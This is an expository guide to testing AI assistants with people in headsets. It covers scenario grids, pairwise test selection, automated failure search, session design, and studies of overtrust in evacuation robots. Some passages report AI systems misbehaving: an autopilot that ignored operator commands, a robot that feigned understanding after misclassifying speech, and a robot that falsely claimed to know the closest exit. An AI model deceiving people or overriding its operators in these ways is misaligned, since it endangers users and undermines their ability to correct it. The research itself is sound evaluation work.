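Sun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Neighbor-Environment Observer*, organised their scenarios as a grid. Their prototype, NEO, helps people who are absorbed in a headset or a computer to deal with interruptions from the room around them. It can, for example, send a small robot to receive a visitor. The grid combines 13 activities with six disruptions, which makes 78 cases:

- Activities: a one-on-one discussion, a game, painting, a group meeting or a film in virtual reality; an interview, a game, writing, a lesson or a film on a PC; using a phone or tablet; reading a book; resting.
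- Disruptions: a visitor knocks, the user gets thirsty, the user has spent more than 20 minutes on a device, the phone rings, the headset battery runs low, the user knocks over a glass of water.

Sun and colleagues ran each case with ten combinations of sensors, using between one and four types. The four types covered the room, the user's body, the software in use and the user's input to it. Accuracy generally rose as they added sensors, and the exceptions show which cue each case depends on and that NEO failed when it lacked that cue. Without the room cameras, NEO never reacted to the visitor. Someone watching a film on a PC looks much like someone resting, and NEO could tell them apart only by checking which window was open.

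NEO could not recognise the spilled glass with any combination of sensors, so it did nothing. It scored zero for 12 of the 13 activities, all except resting, where doing nothing was correct. Sun and colleagues take NEO's accuracy while the user rested, which reached 100 per cent, as a sign that it can tell when not to help. The spilled glass does not support that conclusion, because NEO had not detected the spill. Scoring the resting case and a working case as a matched pair would have revealed the problem, because NEO would have failed the pair by doing nothing in both.

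A grid can also leave out the cue that matters most to users. In a later study with 12 participants, one said he would not want water during a debate but might while chatting, and the list of activities does not make that distinction. Another worried that NEO might open the door to an ex-partner after a break-up, but the grid has only one kind of visitor. The study also covered far less of the grid, because every participant experienced the disruptions during the same activity, a virtual meeting with a professor, and nobody spilled any water.

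### Nine scenarios instead of 72

Grids grow quickly. Suppose that five conditions might affect the invented kitchen assistant:

- noise: quiet, or loud because the extractor fan is on
- light: bright or dim
- the cook's hands: free or busy
- other people: nobody, a child or another adult
- task state: searing, serving with the burner still on, or out of the room with the burner still on

That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, too many for one person in a headset. Many faults, however, need only one or two conditions to coincide, such as a loud fan and a spoken warning that matters only when the cook is out of sight of the pan. A tester can therefore choose a smaller set in which every pair of levels occurs at least once. Nine scenarios are enough:

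| No. | Noise | Light | Hands | Other people | Task state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loud | Dim | Free | Nobody | Searing |
| 2 | Quiet | Bright | Free | Nobody | Serving |
| 3 | Quiet | Bright | Busy | Nobody | Out of the room |
| 4 | Quiet | Bright | Busy | Child | Searing |
| 5 | Quiet | Dim | Busy | Child | Serving |
| 6 | Loud | Bright | Free | Child | Out of the room |
| 7 | Quiet | Bright | Free | Adult | Searing |
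| 8 | Loud | Bright | Busy | Adult | Serving |
| 9 | Quiet | Dim | Busy | Adult | Out of the room |

To check the table, take two columns at a time. Other people and task state have nine pairs between them, and each appears exactly once, so no smaller set could work. Each two-level condition has six pairs with other people and six with task state. Loud noise, for instance, occurs with nobody (1), a child (6) and an adult (8), and with searing (1), serving (8) and being out of the room (6). Quiet occurs with all six of those levels too, and the same check works for light and hands. That leaves the two-level conditions with each other:

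| Pair of conditions | Where the four combinations occur |
|---|---|
| Noise and light | Loud and dim: 1; loud and bright: 6, 8; quiet and dim: 5, 9; quiet and bright: 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Noise and hands | Loud and free: 1, 6; loud and busy: 8; quiet and free: 2, 7; quiet and busy: 3, 4, 5, 9 |
| Light and hands | Dim and free: 1; dim and busy: 5, 9; bright and free: 2, 6, 7; bright and busy: 3, 4, 8 |

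The nine scenarios cover all 57 pairs, but they can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Suppose that in dim light the assistant cannot tell smoke from steam, so it displays a question and waits for the cook to confirm. She can answer aloud or tap the glasses. If the fan is loud, the microphone does not pick up her answer, and if her hands are busy, she cannot tap. If both are true, the assistant keeps waiting and never warns her. This combination of loud noise, dim light and busy hands occurs in nine of the 72 cases but in none of the nine chosen scenarios. Covering every combination of three levels would take 18 scenarios.

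The table lists only the conditions, so the tester still has to state the correct behaviour for each row. In scenario 9, for example, the tester must decide whether the assistant should warn a cook who has left the room if another adult is standing in the kitchen. The selection gives rare and common combinations equal space, so the tester has to weight any overall failure rate by how often each combination occurs in the field.

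### Searching for scenarios automatically

When a computer can run every test by itself, it can also search for scenarios that cause failures. The simplest method is sampling, in which a program chooses the conditions at random. This requires little preparation, but a rare failure may take very many runs to appear. Optimisation makes the search more efficient by scoring how close each run came to failure. In a driving test, the score might be the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian. The program takes the scenarios with the smallest gaps, alters them slightly and runs them again, repeating this until the car hits someone.

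A scenario-description language lets the tester set limits on the search. In Scenic, a language used in driving research, the tester describes a type of scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and the program generates many specific versions of it. Without limits, an optimiser rewarded only for collisions may produce a pedestrian who jumps out too late for any driver to stop, and such a crash reveals no fault in the car.

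Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insertion of real agents behaviors in CARLA autonomous driving simulator* that automated driving turned to simulation early because test drives alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety. In CARLA, an open-source simulator, testers can make cars speed, run red lights or ignore pedestrians, but the simulated pedestrians are a weakness because they follow programmed or recorded behaviour. The researchers therefore gave a real person a headset and motion sensors and placed them in the simulated street, where the car's sensors could detect their body. Their preliminary scenario had one car, one pedestrian and one crossing in sunny weather. Six people tried the system, and some felt no real threat from the traffic.

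This loss of variety is typical when a person has to take part in each run. At five minutes each, 700 runs would take about 58 hours. People also learn from earlier runs. A cook who has already dealt with a pan fire will watch the next pan more closely, so a search that compares her fortieth run with her thirty-ninth will partly measure her experience.

Chambers and colleagues used a program to search for failures before bringing in people. They combined flight modes, throttle positions, wind, safety settings and operator actions into about 160,524 possible tests, and a program acting as the operator ran 700 of them. The team then grouped the results into nine clusters and spent about an hour choosing 29 tests, including abnormal flights typical of a cluster and unusual cases near its edges. Two of the researchers flew these in the simulator with a real hand controller, and the four reviewers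 judged 19 of the 29 problematic. Two of the weaknesses were unexpected. The autopilot could ignore the operator's commands, and one switch on the controller could put the drone into a mode in which it no longer obeyed the controller.

The same approach would suit the kitchen assistant, with a simulated user following a schedule of events in the first stage, but it would find only some of the failures. A phone app told the two researchers what to do and when, so the flights showed what happens after a mistake but not how often operators make one. Field tests had already shown that pilots usually remembered to adjust the throttle during take-off but often set it slightly wrong. The pilots blamed the stress of supervising several drones at once, which could not have been found by searching over the drone's settings.

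### Where scenarios come from

A search can only vary a situation that somebody has already described. Chambers and colleagues took their situations from incident reports. They read 272 issues logged over two years and chose two in which an operator's action had contributed to a failure. In one, a drone climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. Incident reports provide realistic chains of events that few people would invent, but they are biased towards dramatic failures that somebody noticed. A cook is unlikely to report that her glasses didn't warn her about a towel if the towel never caught fire. Some reported faults also don't occur in simulation. One of the team's drones failed at about one in seven take-offs outdoors but never in the simulator.

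Field logs and photographs capture ordinary situations that nobody thought to report, but they contain few dangerous ones. Of the 10,013 building-site photographs Zhou started from, only 70 showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius. Logs from an assistant already on sale are also biased, because people who found it annoying will have switched it off and left no data.

Expert workshops can supply situations that have not happened yet. In *Satori* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), six professional designers of augmented reality each planned an assistant for two of four everyday tasks. Six researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction then discussed how an assistant should infer what a user knows and wants. The designers worked from WikiHow instructions of about seven steps, which gave everyone the same starting point. But such instructions describe a task going well and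 in the right order, so a scenario writer who follows them has to add problems such as a ringing telephone, a missing ingredient or a step done out of order.

Language models can write hundreds of scenarios cheaply, but Umapathi's results suggest that testers should check the behaviour the models label as correct. In one experiment, a model read written descriptions of videos and decided when an assistant should speak, while another system inspected the footage before deciding. The text-only method produced about four times as many labelled clips at a tenth of the cost per clip, but an assistant trained on those clips did worse on other videos than one trained on an unrelated set of real recordings. Umapathi attributes this to facts in the descriptions that were not visible in the footage. A generated kitchen scenario could have the same flaw if it required a warning because "the oil is about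 to ignite" but the glasses could not sense any sign of this.

The instructions given to the model also affect its answers. The system that analysed the footage called for the assistant to speak in 53 per cent of intervals under one set of instructions and in only 11 per cent under a looser set. A tester who asks a language model when the kitchen assistant should interrupt may therefore get an answer that reflects little more than the preference implied by the request.

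## Running sessions with people, and what they show about intent and context

Testers can specify in a scenario what the assistant should do, but they have to run sessions with people wearing headsets to find out what a person will say to the assistant, misunderstand or ignore. They also have to make sure that participants are reacting to the assistant and not to the equipment, the instructions or the order of the tasks.

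### Recruiting and preparing participants

Participants should resemble the intended users in any way that could affect how the assistant fails. In *AI as a Bridge Across Ages*, Du, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested AI helpers for conversations in virtual reality between relatives of different generations. They recruited 12 pairs in China, each with one person aged 15 to 30 and one aged 55 to 78. Most participants preferred to speak their local dialect with family, but the software did not recognise dialects. They switched to standard Mandarin and the conversation flowed less naturally, a problem that a study of university students might have missed.

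Many studies recruit students or colleagues. In *Testing Human-Robot Interaction in Virtual Reality*, Kaszuba, Sabbella and colleagues (2023) tested a virtual robot meant to help people in a vineyard in southern Italy. Most of their participants were engineering students, and the researchers taught them the names of grape varieties so that they would have more to say to the robot. All ten participants in *Sensible Agent* came from the researchers' own organisation and had used augmented-reality headsets before. These participants can show whether a system works at all, but they probably know better than a grape picker how to phrase a request for a machine.

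The team runs a few pilot sessions first, because these usually expose faults it will want to fix. *Beyond Activation* (2026), a study of an augmented-reality assistant, used seven people to refine an earlier version and left their data out of the results for the 25 participants in the main study. Including the pilot data would have mixed results from different versions.

Participants then practise with the equipment. Eleven of the 12 older people in the study by Du and colleagues had never used virtual reality, so they learned the basic controls and then each AI feature in turn, with help from two moderators. Venkatakrishnan, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of an Agent's Clarifying Questioning Behavior During Task-guidance and Collaboration*, prepared people for a sorting task with nine practice trials. Participants followed the agent's instructions in three trials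 and answered its questions in three more. They then worked without the agent, using a manual on the wall, until they had sorted three objects correctly. This last step meant that anyone who later ignored the agent knew how to do the task without it. In the invented kitchen, the cook should likewise practise lifting the pan, adjusting the burner and silencing the assistant before she cooks the steak.

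### What to tell participants

A neutral briefing explains what the assistant can do and how to talk to it, without praising it or hinting that it will fail. This is hard to do. Du and colleagues warned people that the AI's answers might be wrong, to spare them frustration. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Who's That Player?*, told 16 people watching virtual football that the system might misinterpret their questions, and asked them to try to correct it. Such warnings probably make participants more watchful than people using the product at home, so a tester who gives them is likely to overestimate how many errors users would catch.

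Participants' beliefs about who is speaking also affect how they behave. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a chatbot, either in text or through a person who spoke its words aloud. They made fewer attempts to clear up misunderstandings when they knew a machine had produced the words. Testers who compare a hidden wizard with working software should therefore introduce both in the same way.

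Ethics committees generally let testers withhold some details until the end, such as which moments interest them, which errors they planted or that a person is playing the assistant. Testers should not hide anything that could affect a person's decision to take part, including what the headset records, who will see the recordings, the chance of nausea and the right to stop at any time. Hiding the person who plays the assistant is a difficult case, because people may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger. The consent form can at least say that researchers will hear the whole session.

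### Ordering the tasks and asking about them afterwards

Ordinary tasks should come before critical ones, such as a pan fire, because an emergency makes the cook more watchful for the rest of the session. If she first fries an egg while the assistant has nothing to warn her about, the tester also learns how she normally responds to its remarks. Testers can also split the surprises among participants, though staged emergencies need further precautions.

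Ordinary conditions should appear in a balanced order, so that practice and tiredness affect them all equally. Piersigilli and Caruso (2026), in *Proactive Artificial Intelligence*, compared messages that came before, during and after events on a simulated car journey. They used three orders:

- before, during, after
- during, after, before
- after, before, during

Each timing comes first, second and third exactly once. However, "during" directly follows "before" in two of the orders and never directly follows "after". If one condition affects how people judge the next, this design will not cancel the effect. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues avoided the problem by using all six possible orders of their three conditions. *Beyond Activation* took all 25 participants through the same sequence, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a later task from the effect of practice.

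An interview can recover what the logs leave out. A log may show that the cook turned down the heat, but not whether she wanted to or was just following the assistant's instruction. The tester can play back such moments and ask what she was trying to do and what she thought the assistant meant, before telling her what the assistant had inferred. In *RegulAR* (2026), six people carried out real tasks in a headset and could ask GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, about what the headset's camera captured. The researchers then interviewed them about where things had gone wrong, how they had recognised errors and how they had tried to recover. The paper doesn't mention playback.

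In the debriefing, the tester reveals any hidden wizard or planted errors and offers to delete the participant's data. The tester also has to correct any bad advice. For example, if the assistant told the cook to throw water on burning fat, the tester must make sure she knows before she leaves that this is dangerous.

### Motion sickness and missing data

Kaszuba and colleagues limited headset sessions to half an hour to reduce discomfort. Afterwards, they asked participants to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 whether they had suffered from fatigue, headache, eyestrain, vertigo or nausea. People who had used an ordinary screen averaged 1.05, compared with 1.75 for those who had used only the headset and 1.60 for those who had tried the screen first. These averages are low, but a few people could still have felt very ill. People who know that headsets make them sick may also never volunteer.

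VR sickness can be mistaken for a fault in the assistant. A nauseous cook may ignore good advice because she wants the session to end, so testers should note when symptoms begin. Breaks help, and Venkatakrishnan and colleagues had participants rest between rounds for at least five minutes and until they felt ready to continue.

Testers should also report how many people left early, when and why. An early exit can reveal a problem with the assistant, such as that it won't stop talking. All 24 people in the study by Du and colleagues stayed to the end. Testers can also lose data to equipment faults. *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), which studied augmented-reality guidance for cardiopulmonary resuscitation, excluded six of its 36 recruits because of problems such as failed eye tracking or rendering. These losses can bias the sample if they affect some people more than others. For example, 14 of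 the 25 participants in *Beyond Activation* wore glasses, and an eye tracker that worked poorly through lenses would have excluded mostly those people.

### Finding the moment of breakdown

Testers can't watch every part of every recording with equal care, so they look for signs that communication between the person and the assistant has broken down. Each sign can have more than one cause.

| Signal | In the invented kitchen | What else could explain it |
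|---|---|---|
| Gaze | The cook looks back and forth between the pan and the message | The text is hard to read |
| Pause | She stops with the tongs in the air | She is waiting for a slow reply |
| Correction | She says, "No, I want it rare" | The speech recogniser misheard her first request |
| Ignored advice | She leaves the heat up | She did not hear the advice |
| Repeated request | She asks twice how long to sear the steak | The microphone missed the first question |

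Gaze is the fastest of these signals. *Implicit gaze research for XR systems* (2024) reports that eye movements can reveal an error within 500 to 600 milliseconds when people point at objects and select them. It adds that the method needs more research before it can work with other kinds of interaction and error. People may take much longer to notice some errors, such as when an assistant misunderstands how a cook likes her steak.

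Human reviewers are more useful for pauses and confused replies. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of 15 interviews outside virtual reality, two researchers marked every point where the AI interviewer failed to get the information it needed or where the person's next reply showed confusion about what the system was doing. They grouped these points by cause and checked them against notes taken during the calls. The causes were multiple questions asked at once, an interview that ended too soon, long silences and interruptions. Reviewers of headset sessions could use the same procedure and would also see what the person was doing.

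Repeated requests can be an early sign that someone is about to give up. *Feedback by Design* (2026) interviewed 16 users of chat assistants, ten of whom complained that the assistant lost track of context. Their responses to failures ranged from repeating the request to abandoning the assistant.

Users don't always correct an assistant that misunderstands them. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to answer spoken questions about players and moments in a match. In some trials, they added a hidden instruction that steered it towards a plausible but less likely interpretation. The system showed its interpretation in the scene, for example with a badge over the player it had picked. Participants corrected it in only 38 per cent of these trials, even though the researchers had asked them to correct errors. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the effort of putting a correction into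 words. The researchers had also decided in advance what each person probably meant, so some participants may have been satisfied with the answer they got. Either way, a tester who counted only spoken corrections would have missed most of the planted errors.

Du and colleagues saw people accept bad advice too. Their assistant proposed visiting the Forbidden City, Tiananmen Square and the Great Wall in one morning in Beijing, then three more sights in the afternoon. Three pairs adopted the plan, despite the warning that the AI might be wrong. Their behaviour would not have revealed the failure, so the tester has to compare the result with the correct behaviour in the scenario.

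### Is it the assistant or the headset?

Headset controls can themselves cause errors. In *A Real-Time Error Prevention System for Gaze-Based Interaction in Virtual Reality*, Severitt and Castner (2026) studied 41 people who selected virtual objects with their eyes, in some cases combined with head movements. A program that detected unusual eye movements reduced wrong selections by up to 95 per cent with two of the three methods tested. Many of the wrong selections therefore had little to do with what people had decided. For example, if the invented smart glasses had a "call for help" button that responded to gaze, the cook could trigger a call just by reading the label. The call would look like an emergency misfire in the log, even though the button's design caused it.

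To find the source of an error, the tester can compare, in order, what the person did, what the equipment registered, what the assistant received and how it responded. The fault usually lies at the first step where the record goes wrong. A short control test before and after the session also helps. With the assistant switched off, the participant points at a few objects, presses each button and reads some phrases aloud. If the same errors occur then, the assistant did not cause them.

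Some faults lie in the connection between the headset and the language model. In the study by Du and colleagues, an older participant pointed at a picture and asked, "Which section of the Great Wall is this?" The assistant could not answer because it received the words but not the gesture. The headset worked, and a better language model would have done no better with the words alone. To the user, the assistant still lacked context, and the remedy was to send it the pointing data that the headset already had.

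### Which parts of the assistant were real

A study with a scripted assistant shows how people respond to an error, but not how often a real system makes it. Studies with working software can show both if the researchers count the errors. Many studies fall between the two. In *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, a live model interpreted the requests, but the experimenters had set their purpose.

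| Study | People | What the software did live | What the researchers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piersigilli and Caruso | 28 | Nothing beyond playing messages | Wording and timing of every message |
| Venkatakrishnan and colleagues | 54 | Nothing beyond playing instructions and questions | Script for the agent; an experimenter judged spoken answers |
| Du and colleagues | 24, in pairs | Answered questions, made pictures, joined conversations | 3D objects and scenes prepared in advance |
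| Shi and colleagues | 10 | Turned speech and gestures into smart-home rules | Purpose of each rule |
| Kaszuba and colleagues | 56 | Transcribed and classified speech | The robot's movements, in the headset version |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 | Interpreted and answered questions | Hidden instructions that caused some errors |

The live systems used language models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. How people respond to errors probably changes more slowly.

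### When to speak

In Piersigilli and Caruso's study, 28 students aged 22 to 26 rode as tourists in a self-driving car. The assistant told them about attractions, made commercial recommendations and gave safety or fatigue alerts. They answered yes or no, then took off the headset to fill in questionnaires. On a seven-point scale, the average usefulness rating was 4.95 for messages given before an event, 4.74 for those given during it and 3.98 for those given after it. Trust ratings also declined in that order, from 5.43 to 5.22 to 4.90.

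Piersigilli and Caruso also warn that messages during an event demand the most attention. Workload was highest during the event, at 4.17, compared with 3.97 before it and 3.54 after, but the difference between the first two scores could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The low ratings for late messages are unsurprising, since a tip about an attraction is of little use once the car has passed it. Each passenger seems to have received only three messages, one of each kind, and so may have compared an early shopping tip with a late fatigue alert. The researchers did not analyse the yes or no answers or the response times, so the study shows what passengers thought of the timing but not whether it changed what they did. Passengers in a self-driving car also have their hands free, so an interruption would probably disrupt them less than it would someone frying food.

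A real assistant has to decide for itself when to speak. The live helper that Du and colleagues tested spoke up when nobody had said anything for 30 seconds, or when one person had talked for more than a minute while the other stayed silent. It stepped in to balance the conversation in seven of the 12 pairs. One older participant was grateful, having been too excited by a story to notice that nobody else was getting a turn. But the helper also interrupted a grandfather's school story while both he and his grandchild were absorbed in it. It lacked the context to avoid this because its rule measured how long someone had talked, not whether the listener was enjoying it.

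The helper also caused trouble because both relatives heard its remarks. One younger participant said the conversation became awkward after the helper stopped their grandfather from going on. Participants suggested prompts that only the speaker could see. The study had no comparison group and did not count badly timed interruptions, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

### When to ask

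An assistant that is unsure what it is looking at, or what the user wants, can ask. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues tested how much asking people will tolerate. Each of their 54 participants put 90 patterned cubes on numbered shelves, in three rounds of 30. The assistant, a voice with captions, named the right shelf for each cube. Before doing so, it asked a question about every cube, every third cube or every fifth cube, depending on the round. One group of 18 answered easy questions, such as whether the cube had a star on it. Another group counted shapes, and the third counted and then added or subtracted. Anyone who did not want to answer could look up the shelf in the manual on the wall.

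Harder questions and more frequent questions both slowed people down, and frequent hard questions slowed them the most. Easy questions about every cube took about as much time overall as hard questions about every fifth cube, and felt like less effort than hard questions about every third. Average mental demand was 21 out of 100 with easy questions and 52 with hard ones.

Most people never used the manual. Among those who did, the estimated chance of turning to it instead of answering was 24 per cent with easy questions and 59 per cent with hard ones. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The manual was large but inconveniently far away (3.3 metres), so people with a handier alternative might abandon an assistant sooner.

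Venkatakrishnan and colleagues recommend splitting a hard question into several easy ones. This seems sensible, but they did not test it directly, because nobody answered a series of easy questions that together gave the same information as a hard one. In the invented kitchen, "Is there a flame?" is easier to answer than "Is the smoke coming from the oil or the meat?", but a series of easy questions could take time the cook doesn't have.

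The script also had the agent ask whenever it lacked a fact and never name a wrong shelf. This removed the hardest part of the problem, because a real assistant may not detect its own misunderstanding, and then it won't ask.

### Working out what someone meant

In the study by Shi and colleagues, ten participants created rules for a virtual living room with 18 devices. A program described each person's speech, gestures and position in words, and ChatGPT turned the description into a rule, which the participant could check on a panel. The experimenters had given each participant the purpose of the rule, so they could tell when the assistant had misread it. Of 50 complicated rules, the assistant got 38 right the first time, 48 within three rounds of input and all 50 within five.

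That first-time success rate of 76 per cent is well below the 91.7 per cent in the paper's abstract. The higher figure comes from 205 recorded requests, nearly all of them simpler. Ten of the recorded requests combined several difficulties, as the headset tasks did, and the system got only six of those right. These samples are too small to show whether live use made the task easier or harder.

In one recorded request, a typical case of misread intent, a user asked for "the light next to me" to come on when they read. The system chose the lamp beside the user when they made the request, but most people would take it to mean whichever lamp is nearest when the user is reading.

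Participants also changed how they spoke after an error. Once the system had mistaken what someone was pointing at, that person named the device aloud in every later request. These clearer requests make the assistant look better as the session goes on, so testers should report results for early and late tasks separately. The families who gave up their dialect for Mandarin had adapted in a similar way, and a transcript of their later requests would show no problem.

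Kaszuba and colleagues studied a narrower part of intent. Their software classified each sentence as information, a command or a request, and the virtual robot announced the result. Forty people talked to the robot using a screen and 41 using a headset, but 25 of them did both, so there were 56 participants, not the 81 the paper reports. People who used only the headset rated speaking to the robot as less natural than the screen group did (3.56 against 4.35 out of 5), though the difference was not statistically significant. The study aimed to compare the two experiences, and the paper does not report how often the software classified sentences correctly.

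Even a correct classification could have missed the speaker's purpose. "Could you help me in harvesting these grapes?" counted as a request, which the researchers defined as not requiring the robot to interrupt its work, but a worker with a full crate might well mean "now". The robot also moved its head and looked around after any sentence it did not take for a command, to give the impression that it had understood. It did this even when the classification was wrong, which gave participants less reason to correct it.

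## Testing how an assistant behaves in an emergency

A cook who gets a bad answer about searing time can say so and ask again. During a fire, she may have only a few seconds and may simply do what the assistant tells her. Testers therefore need to know whether the emergency mode starts when it should and what people do once it has started. People's behavior is harder to predict. Researchers who study robots that guide people out of buildings got misleading results from their early simulations.

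### Staging the three misfires

An emergency mode that starts without an emergency is the easiest misfire to stage. The tester gives the cook an ordinary task in a scene that looks dangerous, such as one with the smoking steak. If the assistant raises the alarm, the session should continue so the tester can see whether the cook cancels it, how long that takes and whether she responds to the next alarm. The scene contains no real or pretended disaster, so the ethical problems are small. But any outgoing call must go to a dummy number, and someone who runs from an alarm while wearing a headset could hit a real wall.

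A program can play the cook in most tests of how often the assistant fails to detect a fire and start its emergency mode. Measuring how a missed alarm affects people requires real participants, because someone who expects her glasses to warn her may pay less attention to the pan. The tester can switch off the warning, start a virtual fire, and compare cooks who expect a warning with cooks who have no assistant. If the first group takes longer to notice the fire, relying on the assistant has slowed them down. The scene should end at a fixed point, before the flames reach the cook. The tester should then explain that the warning was off, since participants may otherwise think they were careless.

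To test how people respond to wrong directions, the tester has the assistant give them deliberately. The assistant might send the cook past the burning stove to the back door when the front door is closer and clear. She must have had a chance to see the front door, because following bad directions is reasonable if she knows of no other way out. The directions should also be wrong only in that particular kitchen, so that they do no harm after the session. Wrong general advice, such as throwing water on burning fat, could be dangerous later because a participant might remember it and forget the correction. False reassurance should be tested too. The glasses in the Dutch test that wrongly announced an ambulance could have stopped a bystander from calling one.

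Staging an emergency in a real building is harder than simulating one in virtual reality. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, explains that people who believe a staged emergency is real may panic and hurt themselves, while data from people who see through it are doubtful. An ethics board has to approve the deception. On a university campus, people hear about the experiment from each other, so the team may have only a few days to test all the participants. A headset removes the physical danger of smoke and stairs, though participants can still feel real fear.

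### People followed a robot that had just failed

The first experiments ran on ordinary computer screens. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, recruited people online to find their way out of a maze-like simulated office building. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. A good robot could reach the exit in 30 seconds. One bad robot took about 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. The robot performed the same way in both rounds, but participants didn't know this.

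In one version, 106 people played for a one-dollar bonus that shrank as time passed. Of those whose robot had failed, 70 per cent chose it again, although only 40 per cent said they trusted it. In the other version, 129 people had to act as they would in a real emergency and would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. About half of those whose robot had failed rejected it, compared with 3 per cent of those whose robot had done well. Fewer people accepted the robot initially (70 per cent, against 85 per cent in the bonus version), and many said they did not want to trust a machine with their lives.

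The main experiment included only failures that people could spot quickly, so it partly selected for wariness. In pilot sessions, the researchers had tried a robot that searched everywhere except near the exit, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. They dropped this failure and three others because participants took too long to realise that anything was wrong, or never did. This selection weakens the conclusion, which a developer could easily have drawn, that people become warier as the danger becomes more serious.

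Largely the same team then simulated a fire in a real building and reported the result in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). This paper came out before the screen study, which the team had submitted in 2015. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteer had come in by.

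All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although 13 of them had watched it perform badly minutes before. That is a small group, but if each of the 13 had been equally likely to follow or reject the robot, as in the on-screen test, the chance of all of them following it would have been about 1 in 8,000. Exploratory trials brought the total to 42 volunteers, most of them students. In some of these trials, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it in the fire. In others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people did not go back the way they had come, and some headed for the dark room.

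The online and physical experiments differed in more than realism. Online participants chose whether to use the robot from a menu before the timer started, whereas participants in the building found it standing in front of them with its arms out and had to decide to ignore it. The physical robot had also failed only at a harmless errand, while the virtual robot's failure had just led to participants' simulated deaths. Volunteers in a university building may have assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into danger. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests another explanation, that people who feel endangered may hand over responsibility to the robot. The experiments can't separate these causes, and Robinette and colleagues write that it is hard to tell whether the virtual or the physical version is closer to a real emergency.

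Even so, the on-screen results did not match what people did amid smoke and a ringing alarm. Anyone who relied on those results would have worked on regaining people's trust after a robot's mistake, when the more urgent problem was that people followed the robot anyway. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) report a similar result from a later physical experiment. They set off a smoke alarm without warning during sessions with 112 people. A robot offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 per cent followed its guidance.

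Screen studies are still useful for testing whether people understand a direction, though understanding it does not mean they will obey it. Wagner reports that people understood a robot's gestures about equally well in a simulation, on video and in person. Screen studies also make it cheap to compare ways of giving directions. In another one he describes, where the robots had made no earlier mistakes and there was no crowd, 75 per cent of people followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, but only 27 per cent followed when stationary robots passed them from one to the next. Smart glasses may be more like the robot that led people all the way, because they stay with the wearer.

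What a robot says also affects whether people follow it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had a robot make a mistake on the way to a virtual meeting room and then offer to lead people out while a crowd ran the other way. About 12 per cent followed when it gave no message, and 44 per cent when it said that it knew the closest exit. That message was the most persuasive, but it was untrue because the two exits were equally far away. A longer explanation attracted no more followers and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. The crowd makes these rates hard to compare with those from the mock fire, because other people also influence where evacuees go. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* examines that influence separately.

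### Fire and gunfire in a headset

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) built a virtual reality testbed, described in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, hoping to get reactions like those in the mock fire at lower cost. The participant first meets a physical robot, then puts on a headset that shows a copy of the same room and robot. She sits in a swivel chair and walks by sliding her feet. The robot takes her round a quiet university building, explains that she may leave by any exit, and asks her to lead the way out. In the next building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then either a gunman enters, or a fire fills the corridors with smoke and bystanders collapse. In both emergencies, the robot leads her away from clearly marked exits.

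People who have played video games may assume that they have to follow a guide for the story to continue, and a tester would mistake this for trust. The invented kitchen would share this problem. Having participants walk through the quiet building first solves it, because a cook who has already left by the front door knows that she can get out without following the guide.

The 2022 paper describes the method before any results. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 workshop paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes three versions of the shooting. In one, the robot announces an emergency and powers down. In the other two, either a humanoid robot or a less humanlike one tells the participant to hide when she could escape through a nearby exit, then tries to lead her towards the gunman. The version without guidance is essential because some people would hide whatever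 the robot did, and the researchers would otherwise count them as having obeyed. According to the paper, participants took the shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments, but it gives no figures for this.

The headset studies also handled consent differently. Georgia Tech Research Institute says the volunteers in the mock fire did not know the true nature of the project. Holbrook and colleagues told participants beforehand that a program would choose from events that could happen on a campus, possibly including life-threatening emergencies. This gives people a fair chance to refuse, though it probably makes those who stay more watchful. In the scene, a bystander is shot dead in front of the participant. The team was also adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that simulated injuries would hurt. Pain would give people a reason to take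 the danger seriously, but a tester would need a strong justification for inflicting it, which someone testing a kitchen assistant hardly has. Anyone staging a scene like the shooting should screen out people it might traumatise and let participants stop with a single word.

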